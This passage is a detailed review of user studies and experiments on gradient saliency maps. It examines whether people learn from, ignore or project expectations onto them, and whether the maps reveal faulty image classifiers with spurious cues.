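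The planted cues provide better evidence on that point. The decoy in BlockMNIST consists entirely of lines, so an edge filter would mark it in every image. All the saliency methods that Shah and colleagues tested, including guided backpropagation, marked the decoy when the digit could appear in either block and left it dark when the digit was always on top. The lines were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the training. In photographs with no watermark, Google PAIR's maps generally still marked the corner, where there was no outline to copy. These are simple tasks with strong cues, and guided backpropagation does much worse on ordinary photographs. But they show that a map can reflect what a network has learned even when that has nothing to do with the edges in the image.

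## How people react to meaningless heat maps

Even if a map reflects what a network has learned, viewers may ignore it or read something else into it. One way to study this is to show people meaningless maps and see how they react. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) did this in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, with 1,058 online participants who guessed people's ages from photographs of their faces.

### Guessing ages with good and bad maps

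Chu and colleagues chose this task because people and networks both do it moderately well and often disagree. They randomly assigned the participants to thirteen groups. One group guessed without help. Most of the others saw a network's prediction and a statement of the network's accuracy. Some also saw a heat map, with a short guide to reading it and a request to take it into account.

The predictions always came from the same good network, and only the source of the map varied. The true maps were Integrated Gradients maps of that network, and they mostly marked the eyes, lines on the face, and the area around the mouth and nose. The spurious maps came from a second network, which Chu and colleagues had trained on photographs whose backgrounds they made brighter the older the person was. These maps often marked both the face and the background. A program made the random maps without using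 a network, by picking a point near the border of the picture and drawing a cluster of soft blobs around it, away from the face.

| What participants saw | Mean error in years | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 | 9.4–10.5 |
| Prediction | 8.4 | 7.8–9.0 |
| Prediction and true map | 8.0 | 7.5–8.5 |
| Prediction and spurious map | 8.5 | 8.0–9.1 |
| Prediction and random map | 8.7 | 8.1–9.2 |
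| True map without prediction | 9.7 | 9.2–10.3 |
| Prediction and random map, accuracy not stated | 8.0 | 7.6–8.5 |
| Prediction from a cartoon robot called Pat | 8.0 | 7.6–8.5 |

Seeing the model's prediction made people more accurate, but adding a true, spurious or random map made no significant difference. Chu and colleagues also adjusted for how hard each photograph was and how well each person guessed. Compared with guessing without help, the prediction then lowered the error by 1.8 years by itself, 2.2 years with a true map, 1.9 with a spurious map and 1.6 with a random map.

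We would expect this order if the quality of a map mattered a little. The trial had about 83 people per group and a 93% chance of detecting a one-year difference, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. But random maps did as well as true ones when Chu and colleagues withheld the network's accuracy, which suggests that the order is mostly due to chance.

"True" here describes only where a map came from. Chu and colleagues didn't measure whether their Integrated Gradients maps were faithful, and they displayed absolute values, which can preserve an object's outline even when the network's weights are random. Their trial therefore compares maps that look sensible with maps that don't, and can't show how people would respond to a map known to be faithful.

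### Trust, ratings and comments

Chu and colleagues measured trust by the distance between a participant's guess and the network's prediction, counting a smaller distance as more trust. If the network predicts an age of 40 and the participant answers 43, the distance is 3 years. Someone who would have guessed 41 anyway would be close to the prediction without trusting it, but random assignment should make such people equally common in every group.

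Compared with the prediction alone, true maps changed the distance by −0.4 years (95% interval −1.1 to 0.4), spurious maps by 0.5 (−0.4 to 1.2) and random maps by 0.5 (−0.3 to 1.5). None of these changes was significant, but not all are negligible relative to this analysis's baseline of 3.7 years. Chu and colleagues note that the intervals allow for effects of 30% to 40% of the baseline, so the results don't rule out an effect.

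Random maps may have had an effect in one subset, the 1,802 guesses where the participant was fairly accurate and the network wasn't. In these guesses, random maps increased the distance by 1.0 year, with an interval of 0.1 to 2.4, but this wasn't significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The subset is also hard to interpret, because rejecting a bad prediction makes a participant's guess more likely to be accurate, and therefore more likely to be included.

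After the task, participants rated the maps from 1 to 7. The averages were 5.37 for true maps, 5.05 for spurious ones and 4.71 for random ones. The rating for random maps, which showed blobs on the background, may not mean that participants found them convincing, because the question asked both how easy the explanations were to understand and whether they seemed reasonable. A participant could understand a blob on a wall as "the AI looked at the wall", think that absurd, and still give a fairly high rating.

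At least some participants noticed that the maps were faulty. One person with random maps wrote that the network did a poor job of recognising the face, but "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it". Another considered the prediction only slightly because the network seemed to be picking the wrong places. Someone with spurious maps called them "totally out of whack, like on the wall". A few described a rule, such as considering the map if it marked the neck or the skin under the eyes and dismissing it otherwise. We can't tell how common such reactions were, because Chu and colleagues asked about the prediction rather than the map and don't report how many participants noticed the faults.

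Participants may not have studied the maps for long. Those shown a prediction and a true map took 5.9 seconds per photograph, compared with 5.2 seconds for those shown only the prediction.

Following the prediction despite a bad map was also sensible in this trial. The network's average error on these photographs was 8.5 years, compared with 10.0 for people without help, and most participants had read a statement of its accuracy. Anyone who disregarded the prediction because of a random blob would probably have guessed worse. In ordinary use, a map that marks the wall may mean that the network relies on the wall, but here the map and the prediction came from different sources.

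### Ignoring a map and projecting onto it

This trial doesn't show that people treat saliency maps as inkblots. A Rorschach test asks viewers what they see in an ambiguous picture. The random blobs were hardly ambiguous, since they plainly missed the face, and Chu and colleagues asked viewers to give an age, not to explain what the network had used.

The participant who "sort of went with it" correctly saw that the map was wrong and then ignored it, which is indifference. A participant would be projecting if they looked at a blob beside the ear and reported that the network had judged the person's age by their grey hair. In both cases, the participant's guess can stay the same when an experimenter swaps one map for another, so the experimenter can't use the guesses to tell which failure occurred. The remedies also differ, because an indifferent viewer needs a reason to use the map, while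 a viewer who projects already uses it with too much confidence.

To show projection, an experimenter would have to give the same ambiguous map to people with different expectations. Suppose a Grad-CAM blob covers both a bird's beak and its eye. The experimenter tells half the viewers that birdwatchers recognise the species by its beak, and the other half that birdwatchers recognise it by the ring around its eye. Everyone estimates how likely it is that the network relied on the beak rather than the eye, once before seeing the map and once after.

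| Viewers' estimate that the network used the beak | Before the map | After the map, if they learn nothing from it | After the map, if they project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told about the beak | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Told about the eye | 20% | 20% | 10% |

Both groups become more certain after seeing the map, which suggests that their expectations shape how they read it. A difference between their answers wouldn't show this, because they already disagreed before seeing the map. Going from 80% to 90% raises the odds from 4:1 to 9:1, so the first group treats the map as 2.25:1 evidence for the beak, while the second treats it as equally strong evidence for the eye. They can't both be right unless they also have different ideas about how such maps work.

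The experimenter should also show some viewers a map that marks only the beak. Viewers who had expected the eye ought to change their minds. If they don't, they are probably ignoring the map.

### The nearest experiments

No published study appears to have tested how people react to meaningless gradient saliency maps, although several come close. Those studies belong to a larger literature on confirmation bias. *Mitigating Confirmation Bias through Hand-Drawing Videos* (2026) describes this bias as the tendency to seek out and interpret information in ways that fit one's existing beliefs, and lists ambiguity among the factors that contribute to it.

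The closest design uses scatterplots. In *Seeing What You Believe or Believing What You See?*, Xiong, Stokes and colleagues (2022) asked people to estimate the correlation in each of four plots, which was either 0.4 or 0.6. People first saw the axes labelled X and Y, and later saw the same dots with real labels, such as the number of environmental regulations and air quality, or the number of lawyers and annual rainfall. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they believed the two quantities were related.

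In one experiment, 295 people rated how strongly they believed the variables were related after seeing the plots, and in another, 300 people gave their ratings beforehand. In both, each extra point of belief raised the estimated correlation by about 0.02. Overall, people overestimated the correlation by about 0.1 when they believed in the relationship and underestimated it by about 0.1 when they didn't. A control group of 153 people, who saw only letters on the axes both times, ruled out the passage of time as the cause.

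This is good evidence that expectations change how people read a picture, though the effect is modest. It may well be larger for saliency maps, because viewers usually have no way to check their interpretation of a heat map. The participants in this study were estimating correlations, which have a correct value, and they had practised doing so. Xiong and colleagues claim only that beliefs affect what people report, which may differ from what they see.

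Two earlier experiments are even more like an inkblot test. In one, people looked at a figure that could be either the letter B or the number 13, and they tended to see whichever kind of symbol they expected. In the other, people heard a story that explained one pattern in a chart and were then told to ignore the story. They still rated that pattern as more noticeable, and they predicted that people who hadn't heard the story would notice it too. A researcher with a theory about a network could make the same mistake when presenting a saliency map as self-explanatory.

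*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* is the most relevant study that used actual saliency maps, although its maps came from Bayesian Teaching, which doesn't use gradients. Participants saw 89 photographs and chose which of two labels they thought a ResNet-50 had given each one. The 41 people who saw no maps expected the network to have chosen the correct label in 73% of trials, but it had done so for only 30 of the 89 photographs. They seem to have assumed that the network classified the photographs as they would have.

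Another 46 people also saw a map for each photograph. The theory is that such viewers compare the map with the one they would have drawn themselves. If $e$ is the map shown, $e_c$ the average drawing for label $c$, and $P(c)$ the probability that people without a map give to that label, then the probability after seeing the map is

$$P(c \mid e) \propto P(c)\,\exp\!\big[-\lambda\,\big(1-\mathrm{sim}(e, e_c)\big)\big]$$

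Here sim is the cosine similarity, and $\lambda$, which is fitted to the data, determines how much a mismatch counts. Suppose people without a map give "toaster" 70% and "quill" 30%. Suppose also that the map has a similarity of 0.3 to the toaster drawing and 0.8 to the quill drawing, and that $\lambda$ is 4. The map's closer match to the quill drawing multiplies the odds for "toaster" by exp(−2), or about 0.14. The odds fall from 2.33 to 0.32, which lowers "toaster" to 24%. If the map resembled both drawings equally, the percentages would not change.

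The theory's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the participants' answers. Much of that correlation comes from the starting beliefs, but a version of the theory without the maps predicted the answers significantly worse, so the participants were not ignoring the maps. An unexpected map could change their minds, so their expectations did not completely determine their answers.

The formula also implies that two people who would draw different regions should interpret the same map differently, as projection predicts. The study didn't test this, because it used average drawings. It also excluded 95 of the 160 people who had drawn regions for the correct labels, treating drawings far from the consensus as a sign of inattention. This is a reasonable way to get clean averages, but it removes the differences between viewers needed to test projection.

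*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, a 2024 study of maps that highlight words in a text, proposes the term "explanation confirmation bias" for judging an explanation by whether it matches one's expectations. Participants rated maps made by people above Integrated Gradients maps, but only when the answer being explained was correct. Their expectations could explain this pattern, but the study didn't vary those expectations, and the human maps may have been clearer.

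The way a map is displayed can also change how people interpret it. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, showed 90 people Grad-CAM maps of a ResNet-50 as heat maps, contour lines or plain masks. In each of 60 trials, a participant saw nine versions of one map, with different cut-offs or colour ranges, and selected those that captured the object well. For one map of a polar bear, one participant accepted six of the heat maps and another accepted three of the masks. Participants were also more forgiving of maps that covered too much than of those that covered too little.

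Zhao and colleagues deliberately chose a task that kept out expectations about the network, so their results can't show that viewers project their expectations onto a map. They do show that an experiment on projection must keep the display the same for everyone. The display also affects how people read text maps. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) found that a word's length affects how important it seems to people, and that replacing the colours with bars removes this effect.

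### Explanations with no content

People may also respond to an explanation merely because one is given. In an experiment by Langer and colleagues, people at a library copier were asked to let someone else go first. When the request was small, 60% agreed if they heard no reason and 94% if they heard that the person was in a rush. When the reason was "because I have to make copies", which adds no information, 93% agreed.

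Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, adapted this for a nutrition app. Thirty participants used a mock-up to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Ten participants saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw placebo explanations. In one placebo explanation, the app asked for the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

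| | No explanation | Placebo | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The groups are so small that Eiband and colleagues describe the results without testing their significance. The placebo also contained a promise that the recommended meal would give participants the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. The four who chose the salad said they wanted the best result, so some of the effect may come from that promise.

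Eiband and colleagues recommend comparing real explanations with placebos as well as with no explanation, since otherwise an experimenter can't tell whether the content of an explanation matters. The random maps in the age trial served as placebos. They didn't detectably increase trust compared with showing the prediction alone, and estimated trust was slightly lower with them. People may notice a blob on the wrong part of a photograph more readily than a sentence that explains nothing.

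Other experiments also count against a simple placebo effect. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest and gave some of them plausible but unfaithful explanations of an AI's prediction. These people were less likely to follow the AI than those who saw no explanation.

In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that participants significantly underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human. This can be consistent with the age trial because the two experiments measured different things. Nourani and colleagues asked for an opinion of the system, while Chu and colleagues measured how closely people followed individual predictions. A person can think less of a network because of its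 strange maps and still find its answer more convincing than their own guess.

A 2024 review, *How explainable AI affects human performance*, adds that people tend to infer that an AI is correct when its map highlights informative areas. In both cases people seem to judge the network by how plausible its map looks, so their own idea of a good reason influences whether they believe it. That is closer to projection than anything in the age trial, though it affects their trust in the network rather than their reading of the map.

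### Researchers as viewers

Researchers who invent and select saliency methods also judge the maps by eye. Leavitt and Morcos argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) that looking at examples can serve as a Rorschach test for the researcher. A vivid picture gives a feeling of understanding whether or not it accurately reflects what the network computes, and someone choosing a few pictures for a paper can unintentionally pick those that fit the theory.

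They connect this with the doubt about edges. People's eyes are drawn to edges, so a map that emphasises them will look right even if it has little to do with the network. They write that such methods gave "the answer we wanted to hear regardless of whether or not it was true".

This is a plausible account of how guided backpropagation became popular, but it is too broad to describe gradient methods in general, because raw gradient maps usually look like scattered dots. Leavitt and Morcos support it with an argument and case studies, not an experiment on researchers. Some of the field's history also supports it, since Smilkov and colleagues judged SmoothGrad by eye.

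They mainly recommend turning an intuition into a hypothesis that an experiment could refute. They illustrate this with feature-selective neurons, units that respond mainly to one feature, such as curves. The right-hand column below applies the same steps to a saliency map.

| Hypothesis | Leavitt and Morcos's example | A version for a saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Selective neurons are the foundation of how networks work. | The map shows that the beak is the key to this network. |
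| Weak | If selectivity matters, selective neurons should exist. | If the beak matters, some maps should be bright there. |
| Average | If the network needs selective neurons, switching them off should lower its accuracy. | If the network needs the beak, covering it should lower the score for "bird". |
| Strong | The loss should grow with a neuron's selectivity and affect images with its feature. If combinations of neurons matter more, removing those should do more damage. | Covering the beak should lower the score more than covering an equally large part that the map leaves dark. If the network uses the whole outline, both should lower it about equally. |

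The very weak hypothesis is too vague for any result to contradict it. The weak one can be contradicted, but finding a few maps that highlight a beak, among thousands, is little evidence for it. The average one includes a causal claim that can be tested, and the strong one also includes a prediction of what should happen if a rival explanation is right. Leavitt and Morcos also recommend measuring effects instead of inspecting pictures, comparing maps with a baseline such as an edge detector, and running controlled experiments with people.

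A researcher who follows this advice may still project their expectations onto the map, but the source of the interpretation matters less because it has to pass a test that doesn't depend on how the map looks. If covering the beak settles the question, though, the map contributed only the idea of covering it, and a researcher looking at random blobs might have thought of that too. To show that the maps help, a researcher would have to collect hypotheses from people who saw real maps and from people who saw random ones, then check which group's hypotheses pass the test more often.

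## Whether people can detect a faulty model from its saliency maps

If saliency maps carry information about a network and people can read it, people who see the maps should be better at predicting the network's answers and noticing its faults. Participants in the age-guessing trial did as well with random maps as with true ones, but they only had to guess an age. Other studies asked people about the network itself, and in some of them the maps helped a good deal.

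### Four faults and fifteen kinds of map

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, built faulty networks on purpose and checked whether up to fifteen kinds of map revealed the faults. A fault can lie in the training data, in the weights, or in the images that a network receives after training. They tried four:

| Fault | How they produced it | What the maps showed |
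|---|---|---|
| Reliance on the background | Put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest | Most methods marked the background |
| Wrong labels | Swapped "bird" and "dog" for 10% of the training images | Maps of a mislabelled image hardly changed |
| Lost weights | Replaced VGG-16's trained weights with random ones, from the top layer down | Guided backpropagation and its relatives ignored the upper layers |
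| Unfamiliar images | Gave pictures of clothes to networks that had learned digits, animals or ImageNet classes | Maps often looked like those of a network that had learned clothes |

The network in the first row relied on the background, since it was right for 97% of pictures that showed only sky or bamboo. Adebayo and colleagues compared its saliency maps with an ideal map that was bright on the background and black on the animal. Thirteen of the methods produced maps with a structural similarity to this ideal of 0.44 to 0.70, but SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad scored less than 0.08. All fifteen methods scored at least 0.78 against a second ideal map, which was weighted by each method's own map of the empty background, and VarGrad scored highest, at 0.98. The second comparison partly measures whether a method agrees with itself, so the first is better evidence. It still suggests that most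 of the methods marked the background.

The wrong-label test compared the maps of two networks, one trained on an image with its correct label and the other on the same image with a wrong label. The maps' similarity ranged from 0.73 to 0.99. This makes them a poor way to find wrong labels, but it is only weak evidence that they fail to show what a network computes. One wrong label among thousands may barely change the computation, in which case a faithful map should barely change either.

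On pictures of clothes, the raw gradient maps from a network trained on clothes and one trained on digits had a structural similarity of 0.70, but the rank correlation of their pixels was about zero. The figures for Integrated Gradients were almost the same. An engineer who loaded the wrong network by mistake might therefore be misled by the maps' appearance and not notice the error.

### What 54 testers relied on

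Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers were recruited through a university mailing list, and more than 80% had some experience with machine learning. They saw photographs of dogs with the breeds a ResNet-50 predicted and its saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 whether the network was ready for sale. One network was normal, one had random weights in its top layer, and one had been trained on shuffled labels. Another had been trained with each breed against its own background, such as beagles in a canyon. The last condition tested the normal network on breeds it had not been trained on.

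The testers firmly rejected the network with a random top layer, the one trained on shuffled labels, and the one given unfamiliar breeds. They mostly cited the predicted labels as their reason and rarely mentioned the maps. Someone who sees a network label a beagle as a pug can tell that something is wrong without a map, so these three conditions can't show whether the testers were able to read the maps.

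The network that relied on backgrounds is a better test. The testers saw it classify dogs on the same backgrounds as in training, so its labels should have been mostly correct. Their average ratings were:

| | Raw gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal network | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Network that relied on backgrounds | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

The testers rated the faulty network at least a point and a half lower than the normal one with the raw gradient and SmoothGrad, but slightly higher with Integrated Gradients. According to the paper's abstract, people failed to identify faulty networks from the maps, but for two of the three methods this fault seems to have made many testers suspicious. We can't be sure the maps caused the suspicion, because the study had no group without maps, and a beagle in front of a canyon may look odd by itself.

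For every method, most testers said that the faulty network's map didn't highlight the part of the image they had expected. So they judged the network by comparing the map with their own idea of how to recognise a dog. This works when the faulty network relies on something outside the dog. But if a network recognised pugs by their collars, its map would mark the neck, and a tester who expected the network to use the folds of skin there might approve it.

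### A cue that someone suspects and a cue that nobody suspects

The testers could at least see the backgrounds in the photographs, but a hospital that tests a network on its own X-rays may never see the cue that the network learned elsewhere. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this problem with hand and knee X-rays and dog photographs. They added one of three cues to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag with the letters "MGH", a striped pattern, or a blurred background.

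To confirm that a network had learned the cue $c$ for class $j$, they took images that it had not assigned to that class, added the cue, and counted how often its answer changed to $j$:

$$\mathrm{Score}_{c,j} = \Pr\big[\,\text{answer with the cue is } j \;\big|\; \text{answer without the cue is not } j\,\big]$$

If adding the tag to 100 such X-rays changes the network's answer to $j$ for 90 of them, the score is 0.9. A network counted as faulty if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

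The next table gives the structural similarity between maps for the hand X-rays and the hospital tag:

| Maps compared | Raw gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on a tagged X-ray, and an ideal map of the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network on a tagged X-ray, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
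| Faulty and normal networks on an untagged X-ray | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from figures like those in the top row that the maps can reveal a visible cue to someone who already suspects it. But the scores in the second row are not much lower, although the normal network ignores the tag. For the dog photographs, the normal network's raw gradient maps matched the ideal map better than the faulty network's did, at 0.76 against 0.71. Dark areas shared with the ideal map may account for part of these scores. A bright tag in a map is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the tag.

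Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that a network relies on the tag. Suppose the map marks the tag for 90% of networks that rely on it and for 60% of those that don't. Seeing the tag marked multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, from 0.25 to 0.375, which raises the chance only to 27%. An engineer who expected the tag to be the problem could easily take the same map as proof that it is.

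The bottom row of the table covers the case where nobody suspects the tag and none of the available X-rays has one. For guided backpropagation, the two networks' maps are so similar that the fault would be very hard to see. For the other methods, the maps are fairly different, but this may not help the engineer, who usually has no second network for comparison. Woerl and colleagues also found that separately trained networks give different maps even when neither has a fault.

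When the cue was a blurred background, the saliency maps for the hand X-rays had a similarity of only 0.13 to 0.21 to the ideal map, so the methods seem not to reveal this cue even when someone suspects it. However, another table in the paper's appendix lists 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison, so this result is less certain than the one for the tag.

### Why suspicion matters for projection

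A viewer who suspects a specific cue has a hypothesis that a map can contradict. If the network relies on the tag, its maps of tagged X-rays should be bright at the tag, and brighter there than the maps of a network that ignores it. Without a suspected cue, viewers can consider only the hypotheses that occur to them. An engineer who sees bright finger joints on an untagged X-ray will probably conclude that the network estimates age from the joints, because doctors do. The map fits that conclusion, but a network that also relies on the tag could produce the same map.

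So projection is the greater danger when people are looking for unknown faults, which is also when a map would be most useful. Someone who already suspects the tag can test for it more directly than by reading a map. They can add the tag to some X-rays and see whether the model's answers change, as Adebayo and colleagues did to compute their score.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They told some of them about possible misleading cues, and asked everyone how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed network, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Besides SmoothGrad, they tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user defines with example images. The median ratings were:

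| | Not told: normal network | Not told: faulty network | Told: normal network | Told: faulty network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The SmoothGrad maps seem to have raised some doubt about the faulty network among people who weren't told about the cues. They gave it a median rating of 3 with the maps and 4 without them, and the difference in average ratings was statistically significant. However, Adebayo and colleagues emphasise that nobody who wasn't told about the cues conclusively rejected the faulty network. Among people who saw SmoothGrad maps, those who were told about the cues gave the same median ratings as those who weren't, 4 for the normal network and 3 for the faulty one. Their ratings of the faulty network didn't differ significantly from those of people who had been told but saw no explanation.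 Only the group with TCAV rejected the faulty network, and TCAV requires someone to name the concept to test.

The subtitle of *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) takes the opposite position, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. The paper proposes a way to score different kinds of explanation on the same scale. Like the automated tests with planted cues, such a score can show that an explanation contains a trace of the cue, but not that a person would notice it.

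### Predicting answers about cats and horses

People can rate a network highly because its saliency map looks reasonable. Asking them to predict the network's answers avoids this problem, because a wrong idea of how the network works should lead to wrong predictions.

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background whether a VGG-16 would detect the cat or horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar examples along with the network's answers. Half the participants also saw saliency maps of the examples, made by layer-wise relevance propagation. Nobody saw a map of the photograph they were judging, so participants had to apply what they had learned from the examples.

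Participants with maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% without them (p = 0.045). The benefit was small, less than one extra correct prediction out of 14. The maps also changed what people thought the network responded to. Of the features that participants with maps named, 84% were ones a map could highlight, such as legs or an outline. The figure was 55% for participants without maps, who more often mentioned the background or the colours. Participants with maps were no more confident than those without.

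Across both groups, participants predicted 79.4% of the network's correct detections. They did worse than chance on its mistakes, predicting 46.9% of the cases where it detected an animal that wasn't there and 36.7% of the cases where it missed one. They expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in only 42.9%. They seem to have assumed that the network would detect whatever they could see in the image.

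The maps may have reduced that tendency. In their conclusion, Alqaraawi and colleagues give somewhat higher figures for the mistakes, 49.2% and 43.8%, apparently for the participants with maps. If so, it follows that these participants did about nine points better than the others on the network's mistakes and equally well on its correct answers. Almost all of the benefit would then be on the mistakes, which matter most for finding faults. But this is tentative, because the study didn't fully balance the order of the photographs and included none where the network correctly found no animal.

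In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (2020), Hua Shen and Ting-Hao Huang showed 150 online workers photographs that an image classifier had mislabeled, along with the correct labels, and asked which wrong label the classifier had chosen. Accuracy was roughly 10% lower among workers who also saw saliency maps. Choosing a particular wrong label is harder than predicting whether the network will miss a horse. A map may show that the network used an animal's head without indicating which wrong animal the network chose.

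### Huskies, leaves and foxes

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, found much larger benefits. They recruited 1,150 online participants and analysed data from about 240 in each of three tasks. In the first task, the network told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, it sorted leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape. The third used an ordinary ResNet-50 that often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

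In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the network's answers and, in most groups, saliency maps. They then predicted its answers for seven new images, shown without maps. For huskies and foxes, half the network's answers were wrong, so recognizing the animal did not help participants predict the answer. One group saw control maps, which marked eye-catching parts of the photograph without using the network. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions in the last session.

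| Maps shown during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Control maps | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Raw gradient | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| Gradient times input | 67.9 | 79.5 | 62.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.2 | 85.3 | 58.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |
| Occlusion | 78.1 | 82.9 | 55.1 |

Over all three sessions, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad significantly helped participants with the huskies, and the raw gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients significantly helped them with the leaves. No method significantly helped with the foxes. The control maps never helped significantly, so participants didn't do better merely because they had something extra to look at.

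The husky result is the best evidence that people can learn something from a saliency map that they didn't already believe. An untrained viewer would expect a network to recognise a wolf by the animal itself, and the maps apparently led many participants to notice the background instead. The conditions were much easier than those in which people failed to detect unknown cues, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. The snow or grass was large, visible and easy to name, and it appeared in the images that participants studied. Participants also saw the network's mistakes, and anyone who noticed the pattern in them could work out the rule.

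Colin and colleagues suggest that maps failed for the foxes because they show which parts of an image affect the network's output, but not which features of those parts matter. If maps of both species mark the ears, the viewer still doesn't know whether the network responds to their shape, size or colour. To test this, the researchers measured how similar the marked regions of the two classes looked. Maps tended to be less useful when the regions were more alike. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from three tasks that also differ in many other ways.

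They also compared usefulness with faithfulness, which they measured by removing the highest-ranked pixels. Methods with better faithfulness scores were not more useful, and some of the least useful methods had among the best scores. A map that is faithful but speckled may be too hard to read. The scores may also be poor measures of faithfulness, since they depend on what replaces the removed pixels.

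### Benefits and costs across 68 studies

Romy Müller's review, *How explainable AI affects human performance*, covers 68 user studies from 52 publications. It finds that saliency maps can improve people's performance, but often have no detectable effect or make it worse. Maps helped more often in tasks about the network, such as predicting its answers or finding a bias, than in tasks about the image, such as making a diagnosis with the network's help.

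In tasks about the network, saliency maps usually helped people only when the network's answer was wrong, which fits the likely pattern in the cat and horse study. In tasks about the image, the maps usually helped only when the network's answer was right, possibly because a map of a correct answer directs people to the right part of the image, while a map of a wrong answer can make the mistake look justified.

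The review also finds that the choice of saliency method mattered surprisingly little. One method can still be better than another for a given task. Grad-CAM was the best method for the huskies but not for the leaves, and differences like these can cancel out across many tasks. The review set no minimum sample size or standard of quality, so some of the null effects may come from studies too small to detect a benefit.

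### Edge-like maps and people's estimates

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) tested guided backpropagation, which earlier user studies had largely ignored. In the experiment, 166 people saw maps from Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME. LIME alters parts of an image and marks those that affect the model's answer most. Among other tasks, participants used the maps to estimate how accurate an image classifier was.

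Kares and colleagues thought human perception favours edges over surfaces, so before collecting data they predicted that people would prefer guided backpropagation and do best with it. Instead, people trusted the three kinds of map about equally, were about equally satisfied with them, and did best with Grad-CAM. This counts against the idea that people automatically find a map convincing because it resembles an edge drawing. The experiment had no group without maps, so it shows only that Grad-CAM helped more than the other two methods.

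Guided backpropagation nevertheless scored best on the automated measures, which included faithfulness, stability under small changes to the image, and simplicity. Its faults can raise its scores on some of these measures. For example, a map that hardly depends on the later layers may well be stable, because changes in those layers hardly affect it.

### Agreement with a radiologist

In medicine, researchers often evaluate saliency maps by comparing them with an expert's drawing. Saporta and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared maps from seven methods with outlines that radiologists had drawn around signs of disease. One of their measures was intersection over union. If $A$ is the area that the map marks and $B$ the area inside the outline, it is

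$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Grad-CAM generally agreed best with the outlines, but all seven methods agreed less well than other radiologists did. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for signs of disease that were small or had complicated shapes. The coarse grid of a Grad-CAM map could cause that by itself, even if the network had looked in exactly the right place.

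These results are useful to a doctor who wants a program to point at the disease. They don't show whether the maps are faithful to the network. Suppose a network has learned to recognise a collapsed lung by the drain that doctors insert to treat it, and not by the lung itself:

| The network uses | The map marks | Overlap with the radiologist's outline | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lung | The lung | High | Yes |
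| The lung | The drain | Low | No |
| The drain | The drain | Low | Yes |
| The drain | The lung | High | No |

The overlap is high in one case where the map is faithful to the network and in one where it isn't. A low score could mean the map is wrong about the network or the network is wrong about the disease. Kares and colleagues mention this criticism of location measures in general. Colin and colleagues make a similar objection to comparisons with human annotations, which they reject because networks often don't use the features people use.

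In the last row, the faulty network gets a plausible map. If a hospital chose its saliency method by overlap with radiologists' outlines, it would favour methods that produce such maps, and its doctors would find it harder to discover that the network relies on the drain. If other tests have already shown that a method is faithful for a given network, a low overlap suggests the network is using something a radiologist wouldn't. Someone can then check by covering the drain and seeing whether the network's answer changes.
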